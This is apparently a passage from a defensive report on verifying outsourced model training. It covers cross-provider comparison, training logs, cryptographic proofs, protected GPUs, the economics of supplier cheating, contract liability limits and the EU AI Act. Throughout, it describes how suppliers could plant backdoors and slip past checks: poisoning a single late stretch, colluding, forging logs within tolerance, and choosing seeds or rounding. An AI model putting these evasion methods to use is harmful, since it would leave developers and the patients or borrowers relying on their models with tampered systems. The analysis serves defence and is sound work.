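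The method caught all 120 dishonest providers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones, so 99.6% of its verdicts were correct. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives that figure as the share of malicious providers identified. A threshold of 0.1% would have cleared the honest provider, but the researchers could see that only afterwards. If each check wrongly accuses one honest provider in 120, a developer that checks 20 stretches has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm.

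Repeated runs are harder to compare when training starts from random weights, because early training is erratic and honest models drift apart. This is not as worrying as it seems, because backdoors planted that early tend to fade unless the provider keeps reinforcing them, and a developer that fine-tunes a pre-trained model mostly avoids this stage. A high learning rate causes the same difficulty later in training. When the researchers raised it tenfold, the honest models no longer formed a tight group.

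The number of providers is a bigger obstacle. The method needed about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time, however many dishonest ones there were. With only five providers in total, the statistical test had too few distances. The researchers replaced it with a simpler rule for spotting outliers, which made no mistakes, but they admit its threshold was arbitrary and might not suit other settings. Few small developers have accounts with eight clouds or would want to send patients' scans to all of them.

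The main experiments also assume that dishonest providers do not collude or use the same backdoor. If they did, their models would resemble one another, and the developer could mistake them for the honest group. When Jia and colleagues included five identical backdoored copies among 15 models, the method still found the honest majority, but it would be unreliable if there were as many copies as honest models. Three sellers on a GPU marketplace may also be renting out the same owner's machines, which would leave the developer with only one independent provider.

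Attackers who knew about the check also failed to get past it in these tests, even those who knew the exact reference images and trained their backdoored models to imitate an honest one on them. But *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that gets past the method in at least one setting. The attacker nudges the training towards chosen wrong answers while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Su and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

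Zest also works only for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance for models that write text, so Zest cannot be used on many of the language models developers now fine-tune.

### What the check costs

Repeating 5% of the stretches at each of two other providers adds 10% to the bill. For the firm that rents 4,000 GPU-hours a year for about $11,000, that is 400 extra hours and about $1,100.

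If repeating a stretch always exposed any cheating in it, a provider that cheated in 20 stretches would escape detection only if the developer repeated none of them. The chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the developer would catch the provider about 64% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Stretches repeated at two other providers | Added to the bill | Caught after cheating in 1 stretch | Caught after cheating in 5 | Caught after cheating in 20 |
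|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 67% | 99% |

The guarantee in Jia and colleagues covers the worst case, in which the provider plants a working backdoor in a single training step. If the run has T steps and the developer repeats m stretches of k steps, the chance of catching that step is mk/T. Repeating 5% of the run therefore guarantees only a 5% chance, the same as the table's figure for one stretch. The 64% figure assumes the provider needs to cheat 20 times.

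A provider may need to tamper with only one stretch of training. In the fine-tuning experiments of the previous section, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a simple backdoor, and a provider could fit those into one stretch. The best time would be near the end, when little training remains to remove the backdoor. Jia and colleagues point out, though, that the provider doesn't know how many stretches are still to come. The developer can also routinely repeat the last few, which costs little and covers the period when a backdoor is most likely to survive.

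The 10% figure is also too low for the test as the researchers ran it. With one result from each of three providers, the developer has only three distances, too few to tell which pair is honest. The three-provider test worked when each provider ran the job five times. That makes 15 runs of every checked stretch, 14 of them extra, so checking 5% of the training adds 70% to the bill. Using eight providers once each adds 35%. The developer must also download the weights after every stretch. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, 100 stretches come to 1.6 terabytes, and some clouds charge for downloads.

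A cheaper option is to test providers before hiring them, perhaps on made-up data, and then give the real job to one that passed. Jia and colleagues suggest this but note that it fails if a provider behaves well in the trial and cheats later.

### Poisoned data passes the check

If the X-ray firm's own dataset already contains the false claimant's scans, every honest provider will train a model with the same backdoor. The models will agree closely, so comparing them will not reveal the backdoor.

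The check also misses a backdoor that was already in the pre-trained model the firm started from. In some of the experiments, the model had a backdoor before the repeated stretch began, and honest providers who continued training it passed the test as easily as those who started from a clean model. They deserved to pass, but the firm would still have a backdoored model. If the main provider plants a backdoor in a stretch that nobody repeats, later checks won't reveal it either.

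For the same reason, if a stretch fails the check, the firm can't just redo that stretch. It has learned that the provider cheats, and it has no evidence that the earlier, unchecked stretches were trained correctly. It would have to restart from the last weights it can trust, which may be the initial ones.

### Keeping a log of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) relies on a log kept by the provider rather than on several providers at once. The log contains the weights at regular intervals, the training examples used between them, signatures of those examples, and the settings. A verifier can later load one set of weights, repeat the recorded steps and check whether they lead to the next set. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if every repeated step ends within a distance ε of the recorded weights.

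The tolerance ε has to allow for rounding differences between machines, and a forger can exploit it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports that ε is usually set above the error of an honest repeat but far below the distance between two separate training runs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies in which researchers forged logs within such limits. Verifiers may also save work by repeating only the steps with the largest changes, so a cheat who knows this can keep his own changes small. The logs are also large. Saving the weights of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, takes 2.78 gigabytes per step.

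Srivastava and colleagues instead make honest runs match exactly. The provider calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each operation. When a value lies almost halfway between two rounded numbers, different GPUs might round it in opposite directions, so the provider records which way it rounded and the auditor does the same. The auditor's weights were identical to the provider's across three types of GPU. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step.

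If repeating the training produces identical weights, the auditor doesn't need to allow a tolerance. The provider and auditor each compute hashes of their weights throughout the run. If the final hashes differ, they find the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 saved points. A third party can then repeat that step to see who was wrong, which gives the developer much better evidence than an unusual distance between models.

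*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search between two hired providers. It gets identical results by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. If either provider is honest, the developer gets the right model, whereas the statistical test needs about six honest providers. The check would still miss two dishonest providers who return the same wrong model. Several of the researchers work for Gensyn, which is building a network of GPUs from many untrusted owners and has an interest in making such checks work.

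In 2026 two groups tried to avoid the overhead of exact repetition. Su and colleagues compare gradients, the directions in which each training step moves the weights, and allow for the differences they measured between GPUs when no one was cheating. A committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the run, and a provider that fails the check loses a deposit. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma compute a short fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeat random steps on the provider's own machine. The fingerprint mixes the weights so that altering even a few of them changes it.

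| Method | Who or what the developer must trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | At least one auditor | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long; a full audit takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as an ordinary run |
| Arun and colleagues | At least one of the hired providers | At least one more full run, and each run takes 67% longer for a model with 1 billion weights on an A100 |
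| Su and colleagues | Most members of the audit committee | 14.3% more computing, not counting the initial measurements |
| Liu and Sharma | A disguised checking program on the provider's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory for a model with 2 billion weights |

The cheaper methods require more trust. Liu and Sharma assume that the provider can't alter or imitate their checking program, although the provider controls the machine it runs on. They designed the system mainly so that researchers could prove what data a published model was trained on. The method of Su and colleagues does not keep the data private during a dispute, which would rule it out for patients' scans.

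*Hawkeye* might make audits simpler. In it, Badash and colleagues work out exactly how three generations of Nvidia GPUs add and round, which lets them reproduce the GPUs' matrix multiplications on a CPU. The provider doesn't need to keep a rounding log or slow down training, as long as the auditor knows which GPU it used. But training involves other operations too, and a CPU is far too slow to repeat a whole run, so the method suits spot checks.

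### Cryptographic proofs

A provider could also give the developer a mathematical proof that running the agreed program on the agreed data produces the delivered weights. The developer could check this proof without repeating any training or involving a second provider or an auditor. Forging a proof would require breaking the cryptography. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

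Making the proof takes far more computing than the training. Arun and colleagues say it takes at least 10,000 times as much as running the program itself. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took six seconds per step, including the audit, on a larger version of the same network. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, so the time depends heavily on the network and the proof system. In September 2026, Liu and Sharma still considered such proofs usually too slow to be practical.

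Fine-tuning may be the first affordable use of such proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) leaves the downloaded language model unchanged and trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so there is much less to prove. Each step takes about 17 seconds to prove for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice the size, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 or 87 hours to prove. The developer can check the final proof, a file of about 4 megabytes, on a laptop in a fifth of a second. The proving time could be worth it for a bank, but it is out of proportion to a training job that takes five hours.

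### Protected hardware

Confidential computing protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The processor creates an isolated area called a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software can't reach. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that these environments existed only on ordinary processors until Nvidia extended them to GPUs.

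Before sending its data, the developer asks the hardware for an attestation, a signed statement of which software the hardware has loaded. The developer can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer, and releases the data if the statement matches the developer's training program. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that a protected H100 also needs a host processor with the same kind of protection.

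*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the NVLink traffic between GPUs, and that only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100 in protected mode. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both, but no cloud offered it in that mode yet.

By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s, which belong to the same generation as the B100 (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Training took 10% to 13% longer with protection on, or 24% longer in FP8, a number format with fewer digits. Nearly all the delay came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, so a job on a single GPU would probably slow down less. At 13%, the firm with the $11,000 bill would pay about $1,400 more, before any surcharge for protected machines.

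This method comes closest to what the X-ray firm needs. It covers every step, adds little overhead and keeps the scans hidden from the provider, whereas repeating the work elsewhere means giving them to more companies. But the firm has to trust the chipmaker and the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

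An attestation also identifies the program that is running but doesn't show whether that program is sound. If the provider wrote the training software, as in a managed service, the developer still has to read its code or trust it.

### The developer has to fix the random choices

Most training programs derive their random choices from one starting number, the seed. If the provider picks the seed, it can try a thousand and deliver the model that suits it best, and repeating the run with that seed will produce the same model. Repeating the run would also fail to detect a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, like the one Snoogle put in the bank's classifier.

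The developer should therefore choose the seed after the provider has committed to a training program, and give it to everyone who repeats the work. Sharing the seed also makes honest runs more alike, so cheating is easier to see. But a shared seed alone may not be enough. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard random number function gave different results on long inputs even with the same seed, so they had to write their own version of dropout.

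The researchers' rounding log also lets the provider choose which way to round values near the halfway point and search for a combination it likes. But an auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of these recorded choices per step, and all the resulting models come from the right data and settings. The researchers think this is too little freedom to plant a specific backdoor, though they leave the question open.

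### When the provider also designs the training

Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up that wants to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion weights and may lack the expertise as well as the machines. It could hire a company to clean the data, write the training program, choose the settings and run the job.

None of these checks would protect the start-up, because they all compare the training with a specification written by the company that might cheat. If the company adds poisoned examples while cleaning the data, every other cloud will reproduce the backdoor, a cryptographic proof will confirm that the training followed the instructions, and protected hardware will attest that the right program ran. The start-up would need a second expert, with no ties to the first, to read the program and inspect the changes to the data before training starts. This would take a specialist's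 time but hardly any GPU-hours.

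## What contracts, reputation and law do to keep suppliers honest

Nearly all the backdoors described so far are ones researchers planted in their own models. A large cloud company could plant one in a customer's model, but it has little apparent reason to. It earns billions of dollars from customers who trust it with their data, and one proven case of tampering could drive many of them away. This argument is good for the largest clouds but much weaker for small suppliers, and it barely applies to employees and thieves.

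### When cheating pays

Suppose a supplier gains G by corrupting a model, loses L if caught, and expects to be caught with probability p. If it cares only about money, it will cheat when G > pL. L includes lost customers, damages, fines and, for a person, prison.

The amounts below are invented, except for each contractor's loss, which is 13 weeks of work at 20 hours a week, paid at either Mercor's stated average rate or the lowest rate mentioned earlier.

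| Who cheats | Gain | Loss if caught | Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Large data vendor | $1,000,000 | $100,000,000 | 1% |
| Small GPU host | $20,000 | $50,000 | 40% |
| Contractor on $95 an hour | $5,000 | $24,700 | 20% |
| Contractor on $16 an hour | $5,000 | $4,160 | Any chance at all |
| Criminal with stolen credentials | $20,000 | $1,000,000, mostly prison | 2% |

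A developer that repeats 5% of a training run elsewhere has about a 5% chance of catching a provider that cheats in one stretch of the run. On these numbers, that chance is more than enough to deter the large cloud but far too low to deter the small host.

Even the large cloud's reputation does little to deter tampering if p, the chance of discovery, is close to zero. If the developer checks only the validation score, p might be one in 100,000, which would make the expected loss on $1 billion just $10,000. Customers can't punish tampering they never hear about, a common problem with credence goods.

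A backdoor can also be discovered without any test, because somebody has to use it. If Snoogle sold its profile-cleaning service to 1,000 borrowers, and each had a 0.1% chance of revealing the scheme, the chance of exposure would be 63%. At a large company, several employees would also have to keep the secret. These risks probably protect customers of large clouds better than any scan does, but they are much smaller for a backdoor that one person plants and uses once.

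Suppliers may also have motives other than money. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, promises in its customer agreement not to access or use customers' content except to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. This exception is ordinary and no sign of tampering, but a developer worried about a government can't rely on the threat of lost sales to keep a supplier honest.

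### What a small host stands to lose

TensorDock runs a marketplace where private hosts rent out their machines. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) prohibits hosts from accessing customers' data without the company's written consent. A host that breaks the agreement must compensate TensorDock and the customer, and TensorDock can close the host's account and seize its earnings. A host whose hardware loses data can also owe a penalty of up to the previous month's earnings on that server.

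A host that rents out eight H100s at $2 an hour each, 60% of the time, takes in about $7,000 a month, or $5,300 after TensorDock's 25% fee. Hosts must withdraw their money at least once a month, so there is rarely much more than that to seize. The host's duty to pay compensation has no stated limit, but a customer can't collect more than the host owns.

Reputation also requires customers to know whom they dealt with. In *Vast.ai*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain that the Vast.ai marketplace generally discloses only the underlying provider's location. It gives data centres ID numbers, so a customer can avoid one that has caused trouble. But if a dishonest host can return under a new ID, it loses only the time needed to build a new record.

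### Employees and thieves

A cloud provider's employee can profit from a bribe to alter a model even if the provider loses customers as a result. In one reported case of an insider acting against his employer, a ByteDance intern was accused of sabotaging model training, although the models were the company's own and not a customer's.

A thief with a stolen password has no customers to lose. He risks prison only if the developer finds the backdoor and investigators then trace it to him. If those chances are 5% and 10%, he has a 0.5% chance of being caught. If being caught would mean a $1 million loss, his expected loss is only $5,000, against a gain of $20,000.

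The supplier's reputation still helps indirectly. A cloud provider with $1 billion at stake has good reason to spend millions on limiting which employees can access customers' jobs and recording what they do. At a private host, one unsupervised person may hold every password.

### What a lack of reported cases can show

Counting the public cases of providers that backdoored a customer's model can't show how often it happens, because backdoors can go undiscovered. If each backdoor has a 1% chance of discovery, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 would be discovered, and a 5% chance that none of 300 would be. A public record with no cases would therefore be evidence against hundreds of such attacks, but not against dozens.

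Some backdoor discoveries would never become public. A developer that finds a backdoor may keep quiet to avoid alarming its own customers, or because it can't tell whether the provider, the data or a tampered library was responsible. Scans of public repositories, such as those by Reese and colleagues, don't catch these backdoors, because a model that a provider delivers to one customer never appears there.

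### What the standard terms promise

AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers protect their content against loss, access and disclosure. This promise does not mention alteration, and AWS separately refuses to guarantee that content will be "secure or not otherwise lost or altered". An employee who planted a backdoor would still put AWS in breach of its promise about access and use. The customer is less protected when somebody else makes the change, such as an intruder whom AWS took reasonable steps to keep out.

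CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) offer the service "as is" and disclaim any warranty of "system integrity". The company promises to tell customers promptly about data security incidents, but adds that doing so is not an admission of fault.

On a marketplace, the company that takes the payment may accept even less responsibility for the machine. *Runpod No Responsibility for Community Cloud Hosts*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Runpod accepts no responsibility for the actions of the private hosts on its Community Cloud. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, for a service that matches customers with cloud providers, likewise disclaim responsibility for the quality or security of what those providers deliver.

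TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) refers customers to a separate Compute Services Agreement that governs the rental. But the link to that agreement leads back to the terms, so a customer can't easily tell what TensorDock has promised about the machine.

The data vendor, Scale AI, makes the clearest promise about integrity, but only for material the customer sends in. Its *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) commits the company to safeguards that protect the integrity of that material. It sells the finished labels "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate, and says that remote workers may do part of the work.

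All five companies also limit what they will pay. The last column of the table shows what each limit would be for the X-ray firm, assuming it bought nothing else from that supplier. The cloud figures are for a five-hour job at the 2026 prices given earlier, and the data figure is for the firm's order of 5,000 expert labels.

| Supplier | Limit on what it pays | Most the X-ray firm could recover |
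|---|---|---|
| AWS | Fees for the service over 12 months | $34 |
| CoreWeave | Payments over 12 months | $246 |
| TensorDock | $100 or the prepaid amount, whichever is greater | $100 |
| Runpod | $100 or payments over six months, whichever is less | $13 |
| Scale AI | Fees over six months | $5,900 |

The Runpod limit comes from ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap Six Months or $100*, which quotes the terms as of September 2026. Runpod has since revised the document and may have changed this clause. TensorDock's limit applies to its platform terms, and the rental agreement might set a different one. If the firm with 4,000 GPU-hours of work spent $10,760 a year on Runpod's private hosts, it could recover no more than $100.

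These sums are unrelated to the harm a backdoor could do. AWS and Scale AI also refuse to pay for lost profits, so the X-ray firm could not claim for the orders that hospitals cancelled.

A supplier that cheats deliberately may not be able to rely on the liability limit in its contract. The cloud companies and Scale AI all accept that some liability can't be limited by contract. California law, which governs Scale AI's terms, does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. The limits therefore matter most when a supplier was merely careless and an intruder did the damage, and reputation also protects customers least in that case.

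### The medical clause

Scale AI's standard terms also forbid customers to use the labels in activities where an inaccurate label could lead to serious injury or death. The X-ray firm's fracture detector seems to fall under that ban, since a missed fracture can do lasting harm.

If it does, the firm breaks the contract by using the labels for the purpose it bought them for. Scale AI's limit on liability protects only Scale AI, and a customer that breaks the rules on use can also be liable for indirect damages. The firm could therefore owe Scale AI more than the maximum Scale AI could owe it.

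Scale AI's 2022 terms made an exception for health care if the customer signed a business associate agreement, which American law requires before a supplier handles patient records. The 2024 terms make no such exception, although a separately signed contract can replace them. A developer of medical software should ask for such a contract before ordering.

### Proving who altered the model

A claim for damages also depends on showing where the tampering happened. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the customer responsible for its software, its data and any operating system it runs on a virtual server. CoreWeave is responsible for the buildings, the network, the computing hardware and its own platform. The X-ray firm would therefore be responsible for a backdoor that came from a poisoned library it had installed, and CoreWeave for one that came from a tampered server.

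Cloud contracts usually hold the customer responsible when someone uses its stolen password. CoreWeave makes the customer solely responsible for unauthorised access to its account, and AWS does much the same unless its own breach of contract caused the access. If an intruder logs in with a customer's password and replaces its model's weights, the customer therefore usually bears the loss, even though the weights were on the provider's disks.

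A firm can't tell from a backdoored file of weights how the backdoor got there. To find out, it needs its own copy of the data, the hashes of everything it sent, the random seed and the intermediate weights.

### Negotiating better terms

Large customers can write their own contracts. CoreWeave's signed agreement with Meta includes separate exhibits on security standards, data protection and privacy. A small developer that accepts the terms on a website gets none of these.

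AWS, Scale AI and TensorDock all say that conditions in a customer's own paperwork don't count, so a developer can't change their terms by adding conditions to its order. A small training company or data vendor may be more willing to negotiate. The developer could ask it to promise to use only the agreed data and program, keep a log of the run, allow chosen parts to be repeated, and report any unauthorised change as well as any theft.

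A marketplace customer with personal data has somewhat better protection. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* applies the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and obliges the company to report personal data breaches without undue delay. The GDPR counts unlawful alteration as a breach, so the company would have to report tampering with identifiable patients' scans. This duty does not cover changes to anonymous scans, and it may not cover changes to the model's weights.

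The same agreement lets customers audit Vast.ai's security, but the company normally meets this duty by providing its latest SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of its controls. Such a report can show that the company limits access to its systems, but not that a particular customer's training run was carried out honestly. Customers can also choose their hosts. According to Vast.ai's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, the company tests "verified" hosts by hand for reliability, while its data-centre partners must hold ISO 27001, a certificate for managing information security. The X-ray firm should choose a data-centre partner, because a reliability test doesn't show whether a machine's owner is honest.

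### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places the main duty on the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The Act calls this company the "provider", but in the examples here it is the developer. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's loan classifier. Medical software that needs outside approval, such as the X-ray classifier, is normally high-risk too.

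Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", the manipulation of pre-trained components. The article does not require developers to prove that a model has no backdoor, which nobody could do for every kind of model.

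Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with any company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply with the Act. The Act's introduction includes model training among these services, so a managed training service would probably need such an agreement. It is less clear whether a company that only rents out machines would.

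Article 25 does not require an agreement from suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless these are general-purpose AI models. A developer that downloads a free image network therefore has no right to an agreement with its publisher, but must still deal with the risk of model poisoning. Under the same article, a company that turns an existing AI system to a high-risk use takes on the full duties. The original supplier must cooperate with that company unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

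The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

The penalties also fall mainly on the developer. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and for small and medium-sized firms the maximum is the lower of the two. An X-ray firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000. The Act, as adopted in 2024, does not list a supplier's duty to sign an agreement among the duties that carry these fines, so a small developer may need the agreement more than the supplier does.

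### Official guidance and the cost of compliance

*AI Data Security*, the 2025 guide from US and allied agencies, is voluntary and addresses most of its advice to whoever uses the data. It advises developers to check hashes and to consider asking data and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised. A supplier could honestly sign such a certification and still deliver a backdoor it had not noticed. Vendors that sell labels "as is" may refuse to sign one for a small customer.

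When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. For the X-ray firm, the total of €9,000 to €14,500 would be well above the $5,900 it pays for expert labels.

The developer also needs a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. Medical device law already requires the X-ray firm to have such a system, so the Act would add only part of that cost. A small firm that makes credit-scoring software might have to build one for the first time. All of these estimates predate the final law, which lets smaller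 firms use simpler procedures.

The checks against poisoning cost far less. The X-ray firm would need a few hours to inspect scans and about $2 to cover slower training on protected hardware, not counting any surcharge for the machine.
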